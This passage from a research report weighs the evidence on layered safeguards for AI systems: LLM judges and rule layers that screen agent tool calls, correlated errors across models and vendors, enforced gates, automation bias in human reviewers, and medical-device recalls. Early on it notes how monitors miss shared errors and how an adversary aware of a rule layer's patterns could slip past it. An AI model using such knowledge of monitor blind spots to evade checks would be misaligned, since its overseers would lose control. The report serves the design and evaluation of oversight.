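Adding checks does not always reduce misses, because the result depends on how their verdicts are combined. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, tested judges on 1,081 tool calls. The best local judge stopped about 98 per cent of the malicious calls but blocked roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the legitimate ones. A cascade of a smaller local model followed by a cloud model blocked only 1.9 to 6.7 per cent of the legitimate calls, but it stopped about 92 per cent of the malicious ones. We would expect this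 pattern if the second judge can release calls that the first has blocked. A lender that uses its second check this way makes fewer needless refusals but has less protection.

### How far Yang's result carries

Yang also developed the software that contains the rule layer, and all three collections of test actions came from the same project. The rule layer had an advantage on two of them, because the developers had tuned the rules on one and added rules when the other exposed gaps. It missed about 6 per cent of harmful actions in those two collections, but 52.9 per cent in the third, which covered cloud systems that the rules were not written for. Even if a layer with that miss rate fails independently of its partner, it lets through about half of the harmful actions its partner misses.

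The same could happen to the lender. If its engineers wrote the rule layer for payslips, that layer may do very little when applicants start sending statements from gig-work platforms, even though its errors are still unrelated to the model's.

A run on another team's collection of risky computer commands gave a weaker result. Every check missed most of the 558 commands that Yang could compare. On a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (independence), pairs of a rule layer and a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.86 or more in the main test. Pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19, so mixing mechanisms still helped, but much less. When every check misses most commands, there are few that one check misses and another catches.

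Several other limits bear on how much a lender could take from the study:

- People or language models wrote the test actions for the purpose, so the mix may not resemble what agents do in real use. The cloud collection also leaves out actions on whose label a model and an independent person disagreed, which are probably the most ambiguous ones.
- Nobody in the experiment adapted to the checks. Someone who knew the 174 patterns could write a harmful action that matches none of them.
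- The difference between the two sorts of pair is clear only when the three collections are pooled. In each one separately, the margins of error overlap.
- Yang detected no link between the misses of the rule layer and those of the judges, but did not show that they were independent. A formal test of whether any link was small enough to ignore failed.

The cause of the judges' shared misses is also uncertain. Yang estimated that shared difficulty, the cause in Eckhardt and Lee's model, accounts for 32 to 62 per cent of the excess, depending on the measure used. Yang does not treat the rest as proof of another shared flaw.

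The individual miss rates were less stable than the overlap between checks. In one repetition with the same recorded version of the Sonnet judge, false alarms on 379 harmless actions rose from 6 to 76 when the way of delivering the tasks changed. Pairs of judges still overlapped heavily, and the rule layer still overlapped little with any of them. It would be risky for the lender to rely on a miss rate from someone else's test, even of the same model, but the advice to mix mechanisms is better supported.

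The rule layer and the judge, which made up the best pair, are both architectural safeguards because they act while the system runs. The experiment is therefore evidence for combining different mechanisms within one kind of safeguard. It does not compare a runtime check with an assessment before deployment or with a loan officer, so it can't show that any of these could replace another.

### Models from different vendors

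A lender that cannot write rules for its problem could try to get variety by buying its second model from another company. Yang tested this by adding a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Pairs that included this judge scored between 1.26 and 1.34 when referrals counted as misses, about the same as two judges from one vendor.

Larger comparisons have found similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often when both were wrong, so a lender that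 replaces both of its models with better ones may get fewer errors but more overlap among those that remain.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The mean φ between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

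effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.39, the effective number of independent judges is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more similar judges cannot raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

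If the lender let any of the nine models stop an application, a bad one would get through only when all nine were wrong. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these items may have no clear answer, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, so unanimity was still useful, though far from conclusive.

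Checking models' confidence may not expose the errors they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small exploratory test of GPT-4.1 and Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When the models shared a wrong answer, they were often confident in it. On six questions, all four models were wrong. With only 12 shared wrong answers, the overlap between the two vendors' errors was not statistically significant.

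Some models have more in common than others, and it may be possible to choose less similar ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a file-compression program. The models included recent ones such as GPT-5.6. If two models' answers compress much better together than separately, the answers have many patterns in common. Tieman and Markou adjusted this measure for how often each character appears, then checked whether it predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions.

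The compression measure moderately predicted which pairs of models shared errors. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.167 among the pairs it rated most similar and 0.086 among the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of the answers, used alone, did not predict shared errors, which averaged 0.141 among the most similar pairs and 0.139 among the least similar. Choosing two models because they seem to say different things would therefore not have helped. The lender might use the compression measure to draw up a shortlist, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance, and nobody has tested the measure on loan decisions.

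In a conceptual article in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) discusses why changing vendors helps so little. Ghanem lists six things that two models or tools may share: training data, descent from the same earlier model, training procedure and vendor, surrounding software and prompts, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Switching vendors changes the training procedure and perhaps the model's descent, but both vendors have typically trained on much of the same public text. A rule in ordinary code differs from a model in its method of checking, which fits Yang's result. Ghanem also cites two 2026 preprints that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents in place of programmers and found substantial common failure.

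Ghanem proposes a ratio that the lender could calculate itself. It divides a checker's miss rate on the model's own errors by its miss rate on errors from an unrelated source. If staff plant 100 mistakes in old loan files and the checker misses 10, but it misses 30 of 100 genuine mistakes by the lender's model, the ratio is 3. A test on planted mistakes alone would then understate the checker's miss rate on the model's errors by a factor of three. A ratio of 1 would mean that the checker misses both kinds of error equally often.

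### Written policy and enforced gates

The lender could put its repayment cap into the model's instructions or into code outside the model. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) compared these two approaches on invented banking cases in an experiment at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander. A single model, Llama 3.1 70B, had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each case. In one arrangement, the model received the bank's policy as text and applied it. In the other, software enforced part of the policy. For example, the software declined any case with a money-laundering flag and a risk score above 0.7 before the model saw it. The software also rejected thin or repetitive reasoning and controlled how the model generated and chose among candidate decisions.

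On 300 ordinary cases, accuracy rose from 42 per cent with written policy to 91 per cent with enforcement. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for chance, rose from 0.43 to 0.88.

These figures overstate what a real bank could expect. The experimenters produced the correct answers using rules based on the same risk scores, flags and completeness measures as the gates, so the gates and the answer key were bound to agree on many cases. A real bank has no such answer key, and would have little need for the model if it could write one.

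It is also unclear how much of the improvement the gates caused. They decided 32.7 per cent of the cases, so they could have raised accuracy by at most 32.7 points, but accuracy rose by 48.7 points. At least 16 points must have come from something else, perhaps generating three candidate decisions for each case and selecting the best. de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González switched off several parts of the enforced arrangement one at a time, but never switched off only the gates.

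The experiment also scored how informative the deferrals were, because a human reviewer needs to know what is missing from a file. Under written policy, 27 per cent of deferrals contained almost no useful information, compared with 7 per cent under enforcement, though the difference was not statistically significant on ordinary cases. Deferrals that software generated from a template automatically received perfect marks. Of those the model still wrote itself, about 41 per cent were empty. Enforcement reduced the number of explanations the model wrote but did not improve them.

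When the experimenters removed information from the files, accuracy with enforcement fell to 39 per cent, not far above the 33 per cent for written policy. Gates cannot make up for missing inputs. The deferrals, however, received their highest scores, because software can easily report that a file is incomplete. A bank that audited only the quality of its records would have seen an improvement while most decisions were wrong, so it would also need to check the decisions themselves.

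The result gives modest support for taking clear-cut rules out of the prompt and enforcing them in code. It comes from one model tested on invented cases, and it does not show how to handle the two-thirds of cases that no gate decided. Decisions in those cases still varied with how the information was presented. When the experimenters reordered the fields and softened the language about risk, 26 per cent of all decisions changed with enforcement, compared with 33 per cent without it.

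### The same scaffold on different models

Some design measures act only through the model. One is a *scaffold*, here meaning a set of structured prompts, formatting requirements and instructions to verify an answer. Ruddell (2026), in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, applied one scaffold to three small models. Phi-3 passed 25 per cent of the reasoning tests without the scaffold and improved with it. Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 each passed 50 per cent with or without it.

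This is weak evidence about how often scaffolds fail. The models have about 3 to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the systems a bank would rent. Ruddell judged Phi-3's improvement by eye, because the test software had not recorded the model's accuracy with the scaffold. The paper's summary mentions a model that the scaffold made worse, but the results include no such model. However, the study reports two clear cases in which the scaffold had no effect, and one is enough to show that a scaffold's effect can't be taken for granted.

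Ruddell found a similar problem with monitoring. The method looks for a disturbance in a model's internal calculations shortly before the model settles on a wrong answer. On one arithmetic task with deliberately misleading instructions, Phi-3 showed a disturbance 57 tokens (word fragments) before the error, which would leave a second or two to intervene. An instruction-tuned version of Mistral, another small model, showed none. Even for Phi-3, the monitor found the signal in only 34 per cent of runs when word choice included some randomness, a common setting. Ruddell has not published the full formulas, so others cannot easily check the result. The lender could not use this monitor because the lender's vendor does not expose the model's internal calculations.

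These results limit the argument that good design can replace testing. The argument applies to an external guard, like the drone's, which works whatever the untrusted component does. But a scaffold, or a monitor that reads a model's internal signals, works only if the model responds as expected, and the lender can find that out only by trying either one with that model.

Measuring the effect of a guard requires running the model, even when the guard sits entirely outside it. To learn how many harmful approvals its cap prevents, or how many its officers would have caught anyway, the lender has to run real applications through the whole system. If the vendor replaces the model without notice, the cap still blocks the same loans, but an instruction to check every payslip twice may stop working, and the lender would not know until somebody ran the old applications again.

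## Experiments on human review and organisational process

If the vendor replaces the lender's model and an instruction in the prompt stops working, a loan officer may still catch the resulting errors. Officers can make up for a missing trial or a weak rule layer only to the extent that they catch the model's mistakes. The lender can't tell how many they will catch from how well they judge files without the model's recommendation, because seeing it can change an officer's mind.

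### Professionals who receive wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Assessors scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The average score was 84.9 per cent with unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent with the errors. After statistical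 adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

Those averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with correct advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points on average. The comparison group had good AI advice, so the trial does not show whether the physicians would have done better with no AI.

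Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) compared wrong AI advice with no advice in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. On a set of diagnoses that the AI nearly always got wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62 per cent of the time without its predictions and 50 per cent with them. A lender that tested its loan officers on old files without showing them the model's recommendations would probably overestimate how well they check the model.

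Reviewers may also do little to correct a draft written by an AI. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, and they sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarises the result as physicians catching about a quarter to a third of errors.

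If the lender's officers did no better than the physicians, 130 to 150 of its 200 harmful recommendations a month would get through. Process plants give a trained operator tenfold credit, which assumes that only one fault in ten gets past. Four planted errors and 20 physicians are too few to give a precise miss rate, but the difference from one in ten is large.

AI advice can still improve decisions overall. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians across 736 decisions, using a system that cites medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent before they saw the system's answer to 82.6 per cent afterwards. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

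In a randomised trial in lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6 per cent. But the model's prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264. Twelve of those 120, or a tenth, met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The low overall rate is therefore due in large part to the model's accuracy, and the lender cannot assume that a model it has not assessed is as accurate.

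*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and the notes of doctors who did not. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it does not show how many of its mistakes they would have caught.

### Why reviewers miss errors

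Past success makes people check less. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. To establish trust, the experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent even among very experienced ones.

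People also defer more when an output is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. It adds that explanations do not consistently solve the problem and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. An officer at the lender can compare an income figure with a payslip in a minute, but has no quick way to check a prediction that an applicant will default.

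An error that causes no visible failure is especially easy to miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct, failed a visible test, or contained a silent defect, meaning one that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects but remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Most of the lender's errors are silent, since an unjustified refusal looks just like a justified one.

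Time pressure probably makes this worse, though the evidence is weaker. In interviews with 12 regular users of AI, Dissanayake and colleagues heard that people in a hurry cared more about finishing a task than about how the AI had done it. One said they might not even notice the lapse when really busy. These are self-reports, and the interviews did not measure how many errors haste causes.

### Why a good test result may not last

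Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10 per cent of the images showed a cancerous cell, students missed an average of 51.1 per cent of those cells. Miss rates fell as the cells became more common. Taking the majority vote of seven students appeared to increase the miss rate slightly, as voting does when most voters are wrong.

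A standard model of perception explains how this can happen without any loss of skill. Suppose every file arouses some suspicion in the officer. Faulty files arouse more on average than sound ones, but the levels of suspicion for each type follow bell curves that overlap. The officer flags any file that arouses suspicion above a personal threshold. If errors are rare, most flags turn out to be false alarms, so the officer raises the threshold and catches fewer real errors.

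The following numbers are illustrative. In a test where half the recommendations are harmful, officers catch 80 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 20 per cent of the sound ones. In live use, only 200 of the month's 10,000 recommendations are harmful. At the same threshold for flagging, officers would flag 160 of these and 1,960 sound recommendations, so more than nine flags in ten would be false alarms. If they raised the threshold until they wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of sound recommendations, with the same ability to tell harmful from sound, they would catch about 36 per cent of the harmful ones. If they also had time to review only half the recommendations, chosen at random, they would catch about 18 per cent.

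| Officers' working conditions | Harmful recommendations caught, of 200 | Sound recommendations flagged, of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold used in the test | 160 | 1,960 |
| Higher threshold | 71 | 196 |
| Higher threshold, time for half the files | 36 | 98 |

An officer who scored 80 per cent in the test would therefore stop 18 per cent of the harm in practice. The size of the drop depends on the threshold and workload, which are invented. The students labelled images without AI advice, so their results support the direction of the effect but not these numbers.

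### Output that grows faster than review

AI can also produce work faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that each engineer completed. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

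The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. For every 100 changes the company made in early 2025, it was making 310 in the same length of time by April 2026. On these figures, the number with no human reviewer rose from about 11 to about 99.

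Two common measures of quality changed little. Developers merged 91 per cent of proposed changes before and 85 per cent at the end, and the share of changes that undid earlier work ("reverts") fell slightly. The fall in reverts makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, because many serious faults should have forced developers to undo more changes.

The flat rates do not establish that the lost human review was unnecessary. As He and colleagues point out, the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once reviewers become more lenient or software replaces them. A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change, so the revert rate misses undiscovered security holes and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The revert rate also depends on the total number of changes. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, but they became a smaller share of all changes,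 which rose about 1.8 times. Automated review was expanding at the same time and may have caught some faults that people no longer looked for.

For the lender, a steady number of complaints would have the same weakness, because many wrongly refused applicants never find out.

This company had unusually generous AI budgets, and review has not declined to the same extent everywhere. Across 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of code changes made without detectable AI use, the same share as before coding agents arrived. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few prolific users account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found less scrutiny in open-source projects, where most changes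 people made with AI closed without an explicit review.

### Judging first and showing doubt

One proposed remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. Doctors who gave their opinion first therefore still benefited from the AI.

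Answering before seeing the system's answer does not fully protect a correct judgement. Every physician in Chanda and colleagues' experiment answered alone first. In 48 decisions the physician's first answer was right and the system's was wrong, and physicians abandoned their correct answer in 17 of them. They did so in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought a citation supported the system's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. Because everyone answered alone first, the experiment can't show whether physicians who saw the system's answer immediately would have done worse.

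A first judgement is still useful to the lender because it leaves a record of when the officer and the model disagreed and which of them the final decision followed. But officers must read every file in full, which uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

Reviewers can also benefit from a warning about which answers to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The lender would have to pay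 for three more models, and if all three made the same mistake as the first, a green light could make an officer less careful.

### Selective escalation

A lender with too few officers could send them only the doubtful cases. Jabbour and colleagues tested a version of this by withholding an AI's doubtful predictions and telling clinicians that the AI was deferring to them. Clinicians' accuracy was 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when they saw the wrong predictions and 62 per cent without AI. The difference between 55 and 62 per cent was not statistically significant.

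Withholding predictions also increased the rate at which clinicians failed to give a needed treatment, from 31 per cent without AI to 42 per cent. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. An officer could likewise read "no recommendation" as mild evidence against an applicant. The experiment gave the method an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to estimate when it was likely to be wrong.

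Systems with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's. At the lender's volume, the difference is 960 files a month. A lender that chose its model by accuracy alone could badly misjudge how many officers it needs.

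Officers who read only flagged files also cannot catch errors that the flags miss. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in the US food assistance programme. When staff review only flagged cases, the number of jurisdictions that meet the error target falls from 21 to 17 if the AI flags 60 per cent of detectable errors instead of all of them. When staff also give unflagged cases ordinary reviews, the number falls only from 27 to 25. The combined approach is more vulnerable to failed corrections, because flagged cases get no second review. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they suggest that the lender should reserve some of its officers' time for a random sample of unflagged files.

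### Planted errors and authority to stop

Managers can mix test files with known answers into live work and tell reviewers afterwards whether they were right. Epping and colleagues did this in a field experiment with 290 users of a medical image-labelling app. A fifth of the live images showed a cancerous cell. When a fifth of the test images also showed one, individual users missed about 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells. When half the test images showed one, users missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

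They got a better result by asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no. They averaged nine people's answers and corrected them using performance on the test images. This cut the miss rate from 28 per cent, for a majority of nine yes-or-no answers, to about 9 per cent, with false alarms at about 3 per cent. However, a third of the images people labelled were test images, and each live image needed nine opinions. Planting errors would also let the lender keep measuring officers' miss rate, provided the planted errors resemble the model's own.

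Finding an error prevents harm only if the reviewer can act on it. The physicians in these trials gave the final answer, so the results do not show what happens when a manager can overrule the reviewer. If loan officers catch 80 per cent of harmful recommendations but managers accept only half of their objections, the process stops 40 per cent of those recommendations. If officers could stop decisions themselves, the process would stop the full 80 per cent, but each false alarm would delay a sound loan. Authority to suspend the whole system could prevent more harm, but a mistaken stop would do more damage.

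### Change control, incident reporting and independent challenge

Organisations also use procedures that do not depend on one person reading one output. Under *change control*, nobody at the lender can change the model's instructions until someone has tested and approved the change. *Incident reporting* collects mistakes so that staff can look for a common cause. *Independent challenge* gives someone outside the project the job of finding reasons not to go ahead.

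The trials above do not estimate how much harm any of these procedures prevents in AI systems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on AI oversight as mostly conceptual work or controlled studies of artificial tasks. At the lender, change control does not cover an update that the vendor never announces, incident reports omit harms that nobody recognises, and a challenger without trial results may have little to argue from.

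Surgery provides some evidence on how much the results of an organisational procedure can vary. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has the operating team pause at three points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients and major complications from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

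A 2014 study by Urbach and colleagues examined the introduction of a surgical checklist at 101 hospitals in Ontario. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The hospitals had reported using the checklist in almost every operation.

How teams used the checklist may explain part of the difference. The hospitals in the first study introduced it with training and local leadership, whereas Ontario required hospitals to report publicly whether they used it. A team can tick every box without having the conversation the checklist is meant to prompt. But Ontario also started with far fewer deaths and complications, which left less room for improvement. Both studies compared outcomes before and after the checklist was introduced, without a randomised control group, so other changes at the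 first eight hospitals may account for some of their gain. Whatever the explanation, the lender should not treat a record of completed reviews as evidence that the reviews prevent harm.

### What reviewers need from assessment and design

Officers who can reread only some of the files catch far more errors if a trial has shown where the model tends to fail, as it did for the self-employed applicants. The traffic lights in the physicians' experiment gave similar guidance, but other models had to produce them.

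Officers also need a system that makes errors visible and leaves time to act. The lender's software could show the payslip beside the income figure that the model took from it, so that officers can see some errors they would otherwise miss. It should also hold every refusal until an officer has decided, since reversing a refusal later may not help the applicant.

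## Records and incidents from deployed systems

The experiments on filters and reviewers used cases chosen by researchers. Records from systems in use cover real customers and patients, but nobody assigned the safeguards at random, and a harm appears in the records only if somebody noticed it. Medicine has some of the fullest records, because the FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised and a database of recalls.

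### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched the 950 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list to the agency's recall records in November 2024. Nearly all had reached the market by a route that does not require prospective testing on people. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent) a total of 182 times. A recall can be a software correction as well as a withdrawal. Seventy-nine of the recalls (43 per cent) came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 recalls, and delays or loss of function for 44.

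Lee and colleagues used the FDA's public summaries to sort the devices into those with no reported clinical validation, those tested on existing data and those tested in a prospective trial. After they adjusted for type of manufacturer, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6).

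Recalled devices without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on existing data and 2.0 for those tested prospectively. The last two averages are no evidence that prospective testing, the more demanding method, was more effective, though they come from few devices.

A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the numbers, which Lee and colleagues had compiled from the FDA's public records.

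### Why validation might not have prevented the recalls

Validated devices could have fewer recalls even if validation prevented no recalls. This would happen if manufacturers tended to skip validation for devices that were more likely to be recalled for other reasons.

Hardware is one possible reason. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 903 devices, found that manufacturers had recalled about 12 per cent of devices that combined software with hardware and 2 per cent of standalone software. If validation had no effect on either rate, but devices with hardware made up 60 per cent of unvalidated devices and 20 per cent of validated ones (shares invented for illustration), manufacturers would recall 8 per cent of the unvalidated devices and 4 per cent of the validated ones. Validation would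 then appear to halve the recall rate.

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware, along with many other features. Before the adjustment, recall rates were 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical performance study, 7.2 per cent where the information was missing and 2.6 per cent for devices with a study. After it, devices with missing information had a recall rate over time 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. For a typical device with no reported problems, Ren and colleagues estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7 per cent with a study and 4.9 per cent without one, with intervals that overlap almost completely.

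A recall also requires somebody to find the fault and act on it. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices in Lee and colleagues' sample but accounted for 99 per cent of the recalled units. They may have made worse products, perhaps because investors pressed them to launch early, as Lee and colleagues suggest. They may also have sold more units to more hospitals, which would give users more chances to find faults, whereas a faulty device that few people use can go for years without a recall.

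A clinical study would also miss some of the faults. Ren and colleagues found that problems with how people used a device were among those most strongly associated with recall, although that estimate is imprecise too. Trained staff following a trial protocol may never make the mistakes that people make on a busy ward.

Even if the whole difference in the unadjusted rates were causal, a study by every manufacturer would have lowered the recall rate only to 2.6 per cent, or about 23 of the 903 devices instead of 43. More than half of the recalls would still have been needed, and somebody would still have had to find those devices' faults during use.

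Recalls are also a poor substitute for evidence about patients' health, and little such evidence exists to compare them with. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, the vast majority of cleared devices have no linked prospective evaluation of outcomes that matter to patients.

### A sepsis model that did not transfer

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had validated the model, but outside researchers who later tested it in other hospitals got much worse results.

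The usual measure of a sepsis prediction model is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random scores would achieve 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external validations of the first version of Epic's model produced figures between 0.47 and 0.83. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these validations also found that the model had low sensitivity compared with existing hospital care and could generate a heavy load of alerts.

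Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons why Epic's results did not carry over: conditions differ between hospitals, the comparison relied on non-clinical sepsis labels, and the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on the order can do well in a test without giving the doctor new information.

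The lender's trial on old applications could go wrong in the same way. If the old files include officers' requests for extra documents, the model could appear to predict defaults by relying on these signs of an officer's worry. A new application that no officer had read would not include them.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, after independent evaluations had found the first one poor. Hospitals can train the new version on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had done this. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version.

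Even with local training, one hospital could not safely copy another's settings. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases, perhaps far fewer. At the thresholds that caught 60 per cent, 74 to 87 per cent of flagged patients did not have sepsis, so the model's usefulness also depended on staff who could sort through the alerts.

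Depending on the site, between 10 and 30 per cent of sepsis cases met the criteria in the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores at that stage. A hospital that relied on the model alone would have had no usable warning for these patients.

Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, so that neither could influence doctors and distort the results, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. Any organisation that deploys first and plans to assess later may face this difficulty. For example, once the lender's officers rely on the model, switching it off for a fair comparison would disrupt their work.

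The external validations seem to have led Epic to change its product, but they changed only some of its customers' decisions. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the first.

### How little evidence there is on monitoring

Organisations that skip an assessment often promise to monitor the system instead. El Arab and colleagues examined 25 published reviews, found in searches up to February 2026, for evidence on AI in health care after development. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring, but few described mature monitoring in routine care. In one review, by Andersen and colleagues, only 9 of 39 sources described a method that anyone had clinically tested or put into use. Three of the 39 dealt with monitoring for fairness, and one of those described it in practice.

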